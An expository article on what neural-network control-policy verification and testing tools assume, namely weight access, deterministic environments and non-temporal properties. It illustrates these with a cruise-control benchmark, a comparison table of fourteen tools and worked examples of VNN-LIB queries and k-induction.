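# Scope limits of neural-network verification and testing tools: white-box access, deterministic environments and non-temporal properties

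## Control policies and what it means to verify or test one

A control policy is a rule that takes in what an agent observes about a system and returns the action to take next. The agent applies the rule repeatedly while the system runs. For example, an autopilot reads altitude and speed, moves the elevator, and reads them again. Engineers wrote most such rules by hand, but a neural-network policy uses a trained network instead. Its inputs are numbers describing the situation, and its output is an acceleration, a steering angle or a choice among a few manoeuvres. Control researchers have tried neural networks since the 1960s (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*), and deep networks have since extended the idea to inputs as large as camera images.

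Nobody can check a neural-network control policy by reading its source code, because its logic is learned in training. Researchers have therefore built verifiers, which try to prove that a policy never breaks a stated requirement, and testing tools, which search for cases in which it does. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, reviewed 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023 and found that the methods share neither goals nor assumptions. A tool may need the network's weights, a known and deterministic model of the policy's environment, or a failure condition that can be checked at a single moment. Anyone who wants to check a policy must find out which of these they can provide.

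### A car that keeps its distance

A common example is a car on cruise control following another car. The version used here comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. The policy is a small network with five layers of 20 neurons. It takes five inputs: the speed the driver has set (30 m/s), the time gap the driver wants (1.4 s), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car, and the difference in speed between the two cars. Its single output is an acceleration command. The car holds that command for 0.1 s, the control period, and then the network receives new inputs.

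Everything the policy acts on and observes is its environment. Here that means the two cars and the road, and since equations describe them, control engineers also speak of the plant. For each car the equations track a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a:

x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v²

The symbol a_c is the commanded acceleration, and the last term is air drag. The actual acceleration lags the command with a time constant of half a second. In the benchmark scenario, both cars start at a safe distance and the lead car suddenly receives a command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times the following car's speed, or 52 m at 30 m/s.

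In the middle of the permitted starting values, the lead car is 89.5 m ahead and travels at 32.1 m/s, and the follower travels at 30.1 m/s. The network receives these values and returns a command. Over the next tenth of a second the gap widens by about 20 cm, because the lead car is still faster, and the network's next input includes a gap of 89.7 m. The policy and environment therefore run together in a closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. Everett calls this a neural feedback loop and points out that any looseness in an estimate of the network's output carries over into the estimate of its next input, and compounds with each step.

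Much work on neural networks avoids this by looking at one evaluation at a time. "Whenever the gap is under 40 m and shrinking, the output is negative" is a single-call property, meaning a condition on one pass through the network. A policy can satisfy it and still brake far too gently. VNN-COMP, the sister competition to ARCH-COMP, covers networks in isolation, so its results do not establish how a network behaves in a closed loop.

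The usual mathematical model of the loop is a Markov decision process (MDP). artint.info's *Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each such transition. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is then a function from states to actions.

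The car fits this framework with two adjustments. First, an agent in an MDP sees the whole state, as the University of Washington's *MDP notes* point out, but the network does not. The state has six numbers (position, velocity and acceleration for each of the two cars), and the network receives neither acceleration. A policy here is therefore a function of what the agent observes, which may be less than the state. Second, verification and testing replace the reward with a requirement that each run either meets or breaks. A policy's value in an MDP is an average over possible futures, so a policy with an excellent average can still crash in a few of them.

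One such run is called a rollout. MIT's *Online Planning* (2022) presents it as a short program that gets an action from the policy, moves to the next state, and repeats up to a set depth. That depth, measured in steps or seconds, is the time horizon. For the car, the horizon is five seconds, or 50 calls to the network.

The five-second horizon deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The benchmark's equations imply that a car that ignored the lead car and held 30.1 m/s would keep the required gap for the full five seconds, then lose it shortly before eight seconds. No check that stops at five seconds can therefore distinguish that policy from a careful one.

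### Proving and searching

To verify a policy is to prove that a property holds for every case in a stated set, under a stated model. In the car example, the lead car may start anywhere between 90 and 110 m along the road and the follower anywhere between 10 and 11 m, with a small range of speeds for each. That set is infinite, so no one can run every case. Closed-loop verifiers commonly compute a reachable set instead, which is all the states the closed loop can be in at a given time from any permitted start. If no state in that set has a forbidden gap, no run can produce one. Computing the exact set often takes too much computation, so tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones.

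The result can be "proved", "violated" or "unknown", which Sasaki and colleagues label "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

"Proved" means that the property holds in the model for every start in the set, up to the horizon. A verifier is sound if it never gives this answer when the property is false in the model. The result does not apply beyond that set, horizon and model, which differ between papers even for this one car. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the same distance rule but has the lead car brake at −5 and starts the follower only about 60 m behind it. *OVERT* (2021), another verification paper, uses the rule again over 55 steps, so a proof that "the car keeps its distance" would establish a different statement in each of the three papers.

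"Violated" means that there is a counterexample, a concrete start and run in which the requirement fails. The failure need not be a crash. At 30 m/s, a gap of 51 m already breaks the rule. A failing simulation is not quite enough to prove a violation, since simulators round numbers and approximate the motion between steps. The developers of CORA, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, recompute any failing simulated run with reachable sets before they report a violation.

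"Unknown" is the answer people most often misread. It means that the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample, though a tighter method may find one. Suppose the rule requires a gap of at least 52 m, the true gaps at some step lie between 55 and 70 m, and the over-approximation runs from 49 to 74 m. The computed set overlaps the forbidden region although no real run enters it, and the tool cannot distinguish this case from a genuine failure. Tran and colleagues' tool then simulates the car from 1,000 random starts and returns "unsafe" if any run fails, or "unknown" if none does.

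SAT can have opposite meanings in different work. Mazouni and colleagues use it for a requirement that the policy satisfies, while solvers that search for a counterexample use it to mean that one exists. Tran and colleagues define SAT as safe in their text, but their results table lists the networks they count as proved safe under UNSAT. Checking which convention a results column uses can therefore prevent misreading.

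Testing means running the policy on chosen cases to find failures, with no proof that none remain. It takes some way of producing rollouts and a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. For the car the distance rule serves as the oracle. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks of this kind. Falsification looks for any failure at all. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the disturbances (gusts, sensor noise, other drivers). Failure probability estimation computes

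P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

in which x is a sequence of disturbances, f(x) the run it produces, ψ the set of runs that meet the requirement, and the bracket counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Testing scales better than verification. A proof has to account for every possible execution, which is often infeasible for large systems, whereas testing only requires running a simulator. Ten thousand rollouts without a failure raise confidence in a policy but don't guarantee that it will never fail, because no finite number of rollouts can cover a continuous range of starting states.

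Authors differ on what counts as verification and what counts as testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that falsification is called "verification" in one literature and "validation" in another, and that it provides no formal proof in either case. Mazouni and colleagues list a method based on Bayesian optimisation under formal verification. The method picks promising simulations one after another, which is testing by the definitions above.

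### Three restrictions, seen on the car

Corso and colleagues split the problem into a system, an environment and a property, and each restriction applies to one of these parts. A tool that needs the network's weights cannot be used if the supplier ships the cruise controller as a sealed unit. A tool that assumes the lead car's motion is fixed covers only one braking manoeuvre, so it does not cover a driver who brakes, hesitates and brakes again. A tool that checks only single moments can handle "the distance is below 10 m now" but not "the car brakes within two seconds of the warning".

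White-box means with access to the internals, and black-box means without. Both terms need to specify whether they describe the policy or the environment, because a user can have access to one without the other. A carmaker may hold every weight of its own network but have no equations for how people drive. Its customer may have a fully documented traffic model but only be able to query the policy through an interface. The methods in Mazouni and colleagues' review cover all four combinations of access to the policy and the environment. ProVe, by Corsi and colleagues, requires the weights but no knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Deep Statistical Model Checking, by Gros and colleagues, only queries the network for actions but requires a formal, executable model of the environment. A method by Vinzent and colleagues requires both the weights and an environment model, and the testing tool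 MDPFuzz requires neither.

Access to the environment also varies. A tester may have its equations, a simulator whose state they can read, or a simulator that only runs from start to finish. Corso and colleagues point out that some search algorithms work with the second but fail with the third. Having the policy's weights may not help much if the network is very large. Corso and colleagues treat such networks as black boxes because analysis of the weights does not scale to them.

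The restriction to deterministic environments means that the current state and action determine the next state. The benchmark car's environment is deterministic because the lead car's command is −2 throughout. There are still infinitely many possible runs, but exactly one from each starting state.

In a nondeterministic environment, the next state may be any of several, with no probabilities assigned to them. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft example from ARCH-COMP, networks issue a climb or descent advisory every second and the pilot responds. After a "clear of conflict" advisory, the pilot may accelerate at −g/8, 0 or g/8, where g is gravity, and the requirement must hold for every choice. Over ten steps, these three options give up to 59,049 sequences from one starting state. The organisers let tools that cannot handle multiple choices use a single acceleration each time, either the middle one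 or the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. This makes the environment deterministic, so the proof covers only a pilot who always reacts that way. Choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer accounts for only the next step. Since each choice also affects later advisories, this rule is not guaranteed to produce the worst sequence.

A stochastic environment draws the next state from a probability distribution. In the textbook chapter's grid world, a robot that tries to go up does so with probability 0.7 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. For a nondeterministic lead driver, the question is whether any behaviour leads to a violation, but for a stochastic one, who brakes hard with some small probability each second, it is how probable a violation is. A tool built for the first question cannot represent the probabilities.

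The remaining restriction concerns the requirement. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches (Katoen, *Safety and Liveness Properties*). The distance rule is an invariant over 50 steps, but some methods prove invariants over an unlimited number of steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for a related car model with the condition 2Bp ≥ v², where p is the gap, v the relative speed and B the strongest braking. This condition means that the car could still stop in time if it braked fully now. If the condition holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it, it always holds.

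An invariant ranges over time, but Mazouni and colleagues call its violation a "non-temporal failure condition" because one bad state is enough to show the failure, whatever came before it. A temporal property concerns the order or timing of events along a run, so one state is not enough to show that it has been violated. If the warning sounds at step 100, a car that has not braked by step 120, two seconds later, has failed. Yet the gap, speeds and accelerations at step 120 could exactly match those in another run where the warning sounded only half a second earlier and the car still has time to brake. A rule that uses only those numbers cannot tell the two runs apart. Adding a count of the steps since the warning to the state turns the requirement back into a condition on one state, provided the tool accepts an environment with such a clock.

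## Finding out what a tool assumes

Anyone choosing a tool for a trained policy can rule out many candidates before installing anything, by asking six questions about each:

1. What does it need from the policy: the weights, the training data, or only the actions?
2. What does it need from the environment: nothing, a simulator, equations, or a formal model?
3. Can the environment respond in more than one way, and if so, with probabilities or without?
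4. Which properties can the user state?
5. How long a run does the answer cover?
6. What does the answer guarantee?

Papers about a tool usually answer all six, but some of the answers need careful reading.

### Reading the answers

An owner who has the policy's weights may still be unable to use a tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which every verifier read networks in ONNX, a standard file format, so an owner whose network does not convert to ONNX cannot use these tools as they are. Some testing tools need things that an owner may not expect. One by Zolfagharian and colleagues relies on the agent's training data, which a customer who buys only the finished policy will not have. DeepXplore looks for inputs on which several networks disagree, so it needs the weights of at least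 two networks that do the same task.

"No environment model needed" can describe very different tools. A verifier such as ProVe examines single calls to the network, so it cannot show whether a car will crash. A testing tool such as MDPFuzz runs the policy in a simulator, so it can observe crashes without needing the environment's equations. Tools that take equations may still make assumptions about timing. For example, immrax, one of the four tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare, supports only controllers that act continuously, so its results do not quite describe the cruise-control car, which gets a new command every 0.1 s.

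A tool that assumes a "deterministic" system can still accept small, bounded unknowns, though not probabilities. Many closed-loop verifiers pass whole sets of states through the network and the system's equations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) states that these methods rely on "highly accurate and deterministic system models". But one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a car that moves like a unicycle, has an unknown error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration, and a proof must hold for every value of that error.

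A tool's file format can limit which properties it can check, even when its algorithm could handle more. VNN-COMP tools read requirements written in VNN-LIB. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 could not express a property that involves several applications of the same network. An example is "With a smaller gap and everything else equal, the policy brakes at least as hard", which compares the network's outputs for two inputs. The developers released version 2.0 in 2026 to remove this and other limitations, but the competing tools fell back to version 1.0 whenever they encountered a construct they did not support. A user who needs this kind of comparison should check which constructs the chosen tool can read.

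The length of run matters because most mature tools cover only one call to the network. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compare well over a dozen tools and papers and mark only three as covering more than one step. Their labels aren't always definitive. They list NNV 2.0 as a single-step tool, although Tran and colleagues had already used the original NNV on a closed-loop car. Closed-loop tools usually cover a fixed time window. Besides the cruise controller's 5 s, ARCH-COMP uses 10 s for the unicycle and 20 s for one version of a cart on a spring.

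The guarantee is the easiest thing to misread about a tool, because "probabilistic" can mean either that the tool models a random environment or that its answer is only probably right. RNN-ProVe, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is probabilistic in the second sense. It estimates how often a policy with memory violates a requirement, to within an error ε and with confidence 1 − δ. On a navigation task, it estimated a mean violation rate of about 1% on a 4×4 grid, 13% on an 8×8 grid and under 1% on a 16×16 grid.

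ProVe also returns a percentage, but it measures the share of an input region in which the network prefers the wrong action. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this violation rate as an overestimate of the probability that the property fails in a real execution. That doesn't follow unless the policy visits the region fairly evenly. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy influences which states it encounters. For example, a robot that stays close to walls could spend half its time in the 1% of inputs where it turns the wrong way.

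### The 2023 review

Mazouni and colleagues recorded what each method in their review assumes about the policy and the environment. They chose the papers iteratively rather than by keyword search, starting with the 2022 editions of leading AI and software-engineering venues, including AAAI and ICSE, and with papers from three earlier surveys, then following the references. Papers, including preprints, qualified if they dealt with checking decision-making programs and their assumptions fitted a neural-network policy. The final selection had 14 conference papers, three journal articles and one preprint, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023.

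The reviewers acknowledge that this selection is not exhaustive. It shows how widely the assumptions vary, but it is weak evidence of how common each one is in the field.

In their review, Mazouni and colleagues found several reasons why tools have a narrow scope. RNSVerify handles only recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, because its developers set out to verify that type. DeepXplore requires several networks as part of its method. Other tools are restricted because the work is at an early stage. For example, a testing tool by Eniser and colleagues accepts only a single non-temporal failure condition, and its developers left temporal properties for later. The reviewers suggest that future work move from white-box to black-box settings and from deterministic to stochastic environments.

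Restrictions typical of early work can disappear quickly, so it's worth looking for a newer version before rejecting a tool. Vinzent and colleagues' verifier uses predicate abstraction, which groups states by which conditions on a list they meet and then checks the groups. In the version the reviewers examined, users had to supply the conditions by hand. Vinzent and Hoffmann automated that step in 2022, before the review came out.

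The review's other recurring complaints mostly concern testing tools. Users often have to write the mutations that turn one test case into another, which takes knowledge of the application. The tools do little to ensure that mutated cases are realistic, and two tools for testing driving systems, DeepCollision and MORLOT, depend on hand-coded rules to stop the weather from changing too quickly. Some tools have many parameters, and a poor setting can ruin a test. For example, DeepCollision's developers found that changing the traffic at very short intervals sometimes produced chaos. Testing tools can also report spurious failures. Several image-based tools assume that adding fog or rain should leave the steering command unchanged, so they may flag a policy that reacts correctly to the weather.

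### Fourteen tools compared

The table below answers the six questions for 14 tools, half of them from the review. Of the others, a 2023 method by Hashemi and colleagues (described by Manganaris and colleagues) builds a network that scores each starting state by how well the resulting run meets a timed requirement. PT-LiRPA (described by Marzari and colleagues) bounds the probability of an unsafe action when the policy's inputs are uncertain. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP 2026, and CORA and immrax took part in ARCH-COMP 2026. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) trains networks to serve as certificates for a property and uses a solver to check them against the full model. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) score observed runs of a robot against timed rules.

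| Tool | Needs from the policy | Needs from the environment | Choice or chance | Properties | Run covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Statistical Model Checking (2022) | Queries | Formal, executable model | Probabilities | Reaching a goal, avoiding crashes | Whole run | Estimate with a stated error |
| ProVe (2021) | Weights | Nothing | No environment | Which output is larger | One call | Violation rate; proof if zero |
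| Predicate abstraction (2022) | Weights | Formal model | Several outcomes, no probabilities | Invariants | Any length | Proof |
| RNSVerify (2019) | Weights of a recurrent network | Linear model | No probabilities | Temporal | Fixed number of steps | Proof or counterexample |
| Steinmetz and colleagues' tester (2022) | Queries | Full planning model | Deterministic | Whether another policy does better | Whole run | Avoidable failures |
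| Eniser and colleagues' tester (2022) | Queries | Simulator, and a way to make the task easier | Left to the simulator | Invariants | Whole run | Avoidable failures |
| MDPFuzz (2022) | Queries | Simulator | Left to the simulator | Whatever the user's oracle checks | Whole run | Failing runs |
| Hashemi and colleagues' method (2023) | Weights | Accurate model | Deterministic | Temporal | Fixed window | Proof or counterexample |
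| α,β-CROWN (2026) | Weights | Nothing | No environment | Conditions on inputs and outputs | One call | Proof or counterexample |
| PT-LiRPA (2025) | Weights | Nothing | Uncertain inputs only | Conditions on inputs and outputs | One call | Bound on a probability |
| CORA (2026) | Weights | Differential equations | Bounded errors, no probabilities | Staying in a set or reaching one | Fixed window | Proof or violation |
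| immrax (2026) | Weights | Differential equations, continuous control | Bounded errors, no probabilities | Staying in a set or reaching one | Fixed window | Proof |
| Neural proofs (2025) | Weights, as part of the full model | Full model | Probabilities | Temporal | Set by the requirement | Proof |
| ROVER (2025) | Observed runs | Observed runs | Left to the runs | Temporal | Length of each run | Scores on those runs |

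Nine of the 14 tools need the policy's weights, and eight need equations or a formal model of the environment. Six need both, and three need neither.

Neither of those divisions shows whether a tool can handle chance or which properties it can check. Only Deep Statistical Model Checking and neural proofs calculate with probabilities in the environment. Deep Statistical Model Checking treats the policy as a black box, while neural proofs need full knowledge of the model. Predicate abstraction and RNSVerify both require the weights and a formal model. Predicate abstraction allows actions with several possible outcomes, but it checks only whether a run can reach an unsafe state. RNSVerify accepts temporal conditions, but only over a fixed number of steps. Eniser and colleagues' tester needs very little access but accepts only invariants.

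MDPFuzz and ROVER have none of the three restrictions, but neither proves anything about unobserved runs. Sakano and colleagues say that ROVER doesn't address coverage or rare events. In one of their experiments they scored 100 runs of a policy in a racing game, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs would very probably not appear among them. Deep Statistical Model Checking comes closer to providing a guarantee without these restrictions, since it needs no weights, allows randomness and reports its error. However, it requires someone to write a formal model.

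Every tool in the table that can return a proof needs the weights.

### Why proofs come with restrictions

Querying a policy network shows its output at one input, but a proof has to cover every input in a region. Without a known limit on how quickly the output can change, queries at two points don't constrain what the network does between them. Manganaris and colleagues describe an algorithm that samples starting states densely and estimates how quickly the score for a run can change, then uses that estimate to cover the states in between. The result can be no more reliable than the estimate. With access to the weights, a tool can calculate bounds on the output for a whole region at once.

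Calculating those bounds exactly takes a lot of computation. Many policies use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so each neuron has two modes. The networks in the VerticalCAS aircraft benchmark have five hidden layers of 20 such neurons each, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of modes. Verifiers can discard most combinations without examining them, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

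Approximation can greatly reduce this work. Marzari and colleagues tested tools on finding the whole set of inputs that lead an aircraft policy to an unsafe action. The exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, which works by sampling, covered 90.5% of the unsafe set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This is useful for finding where a policy goes wrong, but it misses almost a tenth of the unsafe inputs.

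In a closed loop, the number of possible sequences also grows over time, as it does with the pilot's choices in VerticalCAS. If the lead driver had even two choices at each of the cruise controller's 50 steps, there would be about 10¹⁵ sequences, which a deterministic environment reduces to one. Tools that check a single network call avoid this growth by leaving out the environment. Tools such as CORA avoid it by carrying all the possible responses forward as one set, but the overestimate in that set compounds at each step and may eventually leave it too wide to prove anything.

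Probabilities make the task even harder, because the tool must also work out how likely each sequence is. Deep Statistical Model Checking draws sample runs from the model instead of adding up all these probabilities, so it returns an estimate.

Temporal properties multiply the number of states. A step counter turns the two-second braking rule into a condition on one state. The counter can take 21 values (no warning pending, or one of 20 steps), so it multiplies the number of states by 21. A second, independent deadline of the same length raises the factor to 441. Marzari and colleagues note that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original. Checking an invariant doesn't require keeping track of earlier steps, so a tool that accepts only invariants avoids this increase.

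Manganaris and colleagues find the same trade-off across robot-policy verification. Methods that support richer properties typically scale less well and require stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy. The methods with the broadest support for temporal properties replace the environment with a finite set of discrete states. The number of states can explode, and Manganaris and colleagues consider a faithful discrete model unrealistic in most cases.

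### Why testing tools have restrictions too

Testing tools don't try to cover every case, so they avoid most of this growth. Their restrictions often come from the test oracle. A crash is easy to detect, but it doesn't always mean the policy is at fault. If the cruise-control car starts at 30 m/s, 5 m behind a stationary lorry, it will crash under every policy.

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore count a failure as a bug only if another policy would do better. To check this, their tester uses search methods from AI planning, which require a full description of the environment and a single known result for each action. If chance affected the results, a better outcome on one run could be luck. Because the environment is known and deterministic, the tester can use these methods as the missing oracle to decide whether a failure is a bug.

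Eniser and colleagues get their oracle by making the task easier. A policy that succeeds on the original task but fails on the easier one has a bug, because it has already handled something harder. The comparison works only if it is clear which task is easier. With an invariant it often is, since removing a parked car from the road removes some of the crash states and adds none. With a timed rule it is harder to tell, because removing the parked car might also delay or prevent a warning, which would change the deadline for braking. The developers have not given this as their reason for starting with invariants, but it suggests that extending the method to temporal properties would take more than a new input format.

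DeepXplore needs more than one network because it uses disagreement between networks as its oracle. MDPFuzz avoids all of these requirements by leaving the oracle to the user, who has to write a new one for each application.

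## Writing the requirement: failures in one state and failures over time

A requirement usually starts as an English sentence, such as "keep a safe distance" or "brake when the warning sounds", and someone has to turn it into a condition a tool can check. Which tools can check it depends largely on how much of a run is needed to tell that the policy has failed.

The table below defines five kinds of property. In it, π is the policy, x is an input to the policy, and s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states of the closed loop at successive steps. A condition on states must hold for every run the environment permits.

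| Property | Formal condition | Example | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call | π(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X | If the gap is under 40 m and shrinking, the command is negative | One input |
| Invariant | sₜ ∈ Safe for every t | The gap is never below the required distance | One state |
| Reach and avoid, with a deadline | sₜ ∈ Goal for some t ≤ T, and sᵢ ∉ Hazard for every i ≤ t | The car reaches its exit within ten minutes without a collision | A hazard before the goal, or T steps without the goal |
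| Response with a deadline | Whenever sₜ ∈ Warning, sⱼ ∈ Braking for some j from t to t + k | The car brakes within 20 steps (two seconds) of a warning | A warning and the k steps after it |
| Liveness | sₜ ∈ Goal for some t | The car eventually reaches its exit | No finite run is enough |

A car that has driven for ten minutes without reaching its exit has violated a requirement to arrive within ten minutes. However long it drives, it has not violated a requirement to arrive eventually, because it might still do so. Logicians call a requirement a safety property if every violation can be detected after a finite run and nothing that happens later can repair it. Both properties with deadlines are therefore safety properties, even though reaching an exit sounds more like progress than safety. Requirements about probabilities, or about what the policy could still do from each state, need other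 logics.

### Queries that describe a counterexample

VNN-LIB, the format that VNN-COMP tools read, suits single-call properties best. A query describes a counterexample to the requirement. To check that the cruise controller's command is negative whenever the gap is under 40 m and shrinking, the user asks for an input with a gap under 40 m, a lead car slower than the follower, and a command of zero or more. If the tool finds one, the query is satisfiable and the policy breaks the requirement. If it shows that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the requirement.

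This reversal makes mistakes easy. A user who writes the requirement itself, with a negative command, will get "satisfiable" if the policy meets it for even one input, which shows almost nothing. Contradictory input ranges, such as a gap both under 40 m and over 400 m, make the query unsatisfiable for every policy, and the result looks like a proof. The user can check for this by running the query once without its output condition, which should return "satisfiable" unless the ranges contradict each other.

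Version 1.0 of the format assumes one network with one input array and one output array. It also has no formal syntax, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that developers of different tools implemented incompatible variants. Descriptions of its arithmetic also differ. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, while Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among those that version 1.0 could not express.

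People who proposed benchmarks for the competition often got around these limits by changing the network. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. It has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the scene. The requirement is that the output y stays in a band around a linear function of the input x:

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U

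Here A and b define the linear function, and L and U set the width of the band. The limits on y change with x, so fixed bounds on the output cannot express them. An added connection copies the input values to the output, and a linear layer then forms the equation, which leaves a condition on outputs alone.

In ml4acopf, a network predicts operating settings for a power grid, and the requirement limits how far those settings may violate physical constraints. Some of the constraints contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support. The proposers therefore added a second component to the network that calculates each violation. This made the query simple, but tools must handle trigonometric functions inside the network. Bright, a verifier that supports only ReLU activations, did not enter this benchmark.

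Users whose requirement involved two networks, or two calls to the same one, merged them into a single file. Roy and colleagues object that this prevents a solver from reusing what it derives about one copy when analyzing the other. The merged file also differs from the one the owner will deploy.

Version 2.0 removes the need for most of this merging. A query declares each network by name, with any number of inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. It can also declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights. The following query describes a violation of "with a smaller gap and everything else equal, the policy brakes at least as hard". Inputs 0 to 4 are the set speed, the time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the speed difference. The query omits the version line and input ranges.

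```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [5])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [5])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (== A[2] C[2]))
(assert (== A[4] C[4]))
(assert (< C[3] A[3]))
(assert (> D[0] B[0]))
```

A solution is a pair of situations that differ only in the gap, with a higher acceleration command for the smaller gap. The equal-to line declares that f and g are the same network, so the solver can reuse bounds from one for the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency greatly but report no timings.

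The LinearizeNN requirement no longer needs a modified network either, since one assertion can now combine inputs and outputs. The ml4acopf workaround is still necessary because version 2.0 supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification, but only four benchmarks in the whole competition were available only in that version. They account for 200 of the 3,618 instances, so the overall results are weak evidence of how well tools handle the new constructs. Version 2.0 also defines a standard command line that lets a tool report that it supports only single-network queries.

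### From several calls to a run

Several applications of a network in one query do not by themselves make a run. The two calls above have no order in time. But a user can make the second call follow the first by replacing the assertions about C with ones that calculate C from A and B. Suppose that the lead car holds a constant speed, that the car's acceleration follows its command without delay, and that the speed difference is the lead car's speed minus the follower's. After one control period of 0.1 s, the inputs that change are roughly:

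- own speed: C[2] = A[2] + 0.1·B[0]
- distance: C[3] = A[3] + 0.1·A[4]
- speed difference: C[4] = A[4] − 0.1·B[0]

Doing this for k steps is called bounded unrolling. If o(s) is what the policy observes in state s, and f gives the next state, the query asks whether there are states s₀ to sₖ such that:

s₀ ∈ Start,  sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, π(o(sᵢ))) for every i < k,  and sᵢ ∈ Bad for some i ≤ k

If no such states exist, no run fails within k steps. The same approach works for deadlines, since the user can write out "no braking at step 1, no braking at step 2" and so on.

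Version 2.0 can therefore express questions about runs of a fixed length, but the user has to do the temporal reasoning. The language has no operators for "always" or "until", and a query contains a fixed list of networks. The environment's equations must use only the three arithmetic operations, or the user must supply them as another network. Every variable must belong to a declared network, so if the policy does not observe a quantity, such as the car's current acceleration, the user must express it in terms of other variables or add a network to introduce it. For a physical system, the answer applies only to the step-by-step approximation in the query.

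Unrolling makes the problem much larger. The cruise controller has 100 hidden neurons, so its five-second benchmark needs 50 copies, or 5,000 neurons in total. RNSVerify, the tool for policies with memory, unrolls a recurrent network in one of two ways. It can feed in all the observations at the start and carry them forward, or bring in each observation at the step that uses it. Mazouni and colleagues report that the second method always performed better, because it needs fewer variables and constraints, but the tool still had trouble scaling.

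Even a successful unrolled proof does not cover step k + 1. One way to remove that limit is k-induction, which uses two queries to prove an invariant for runs of any length. The base case checks whether any run from a permitted start fails within its first k states. The induction step checks whether any k consecutive safe states, linked by the policy and the environment, can lead to an unsafe one. These k states need not be reachable in a real run. If both queries are unsatisfiable, the first k states of every run are safe, and so is every state after them.

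The induction step often fails at first because of states that no run would reach. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s, 52.5 m behind a lead car at a steady 10 m/s. The gap is just above the required 52 m, but a tenth of a second later it will be about 50.5 m, and no realistic braking can prevent a violation. With k = 1, the solver can return this state as a counterexample even if the policy would have braked long before reaching it.

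With a larger k, the solver must also find a history for that state. If the policy brakes at 3 m/s² throughout the approach, the follower must have been travelling at 33 m/s a second earlier and 36 m/s the second before that. If the car cannot exceed 45 m/s, the history can go back no more than five seconds, so ruling out this state takes a k of about 50, which requires as many copies of the network as the original benchmark. A user can sometimes avoid this by proving a stronger invariant, such as one that requires enough room to stop, for which k = 1 may be enough.

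The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP uses this idea with k = 1. It combines the control policy, the system's dynamics and a neural safety certificate (a network that marks out a set of states) into one network. The tool checks that every state in the set respects the constraints and that one step from any of them stays in the set. A tool that checks single network calls can therefore help prove a property of an unlimited run, if someone has found a suitable certificate. Barrier functions work on a similar principle.

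### Turning a timed rule into an invariant

As with the braking deadline, adding a counter to the state can turn many timed rules into invariants. Consider this one: "The warning lamp must not stay on for more than three steps in a row while speed is 2 m/s or more." The counter for this rule starts at 0 and changes at each step as follows:

- If the lamp is on and the speed is at least 2 m/s, add 1.
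- Otherwise, return to 0.
- Once the count reaches 4, keep it there.

The rule is now the invariant "the count is never 4". In the run below, the lamp is on throughout.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The lamp and speed are the same at steps 7 and 8, but only step 8 is a failure.

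Writing the counter also exposes an ambiguity in the English rule. This counter resets when the speed is below 2 m/s, but the rule could also mean that the count pauses. The count would then stay at 3 during step 4, and the run would fail at step 5. An engineer should settle this with whoever wrote the requirement before running any tool.

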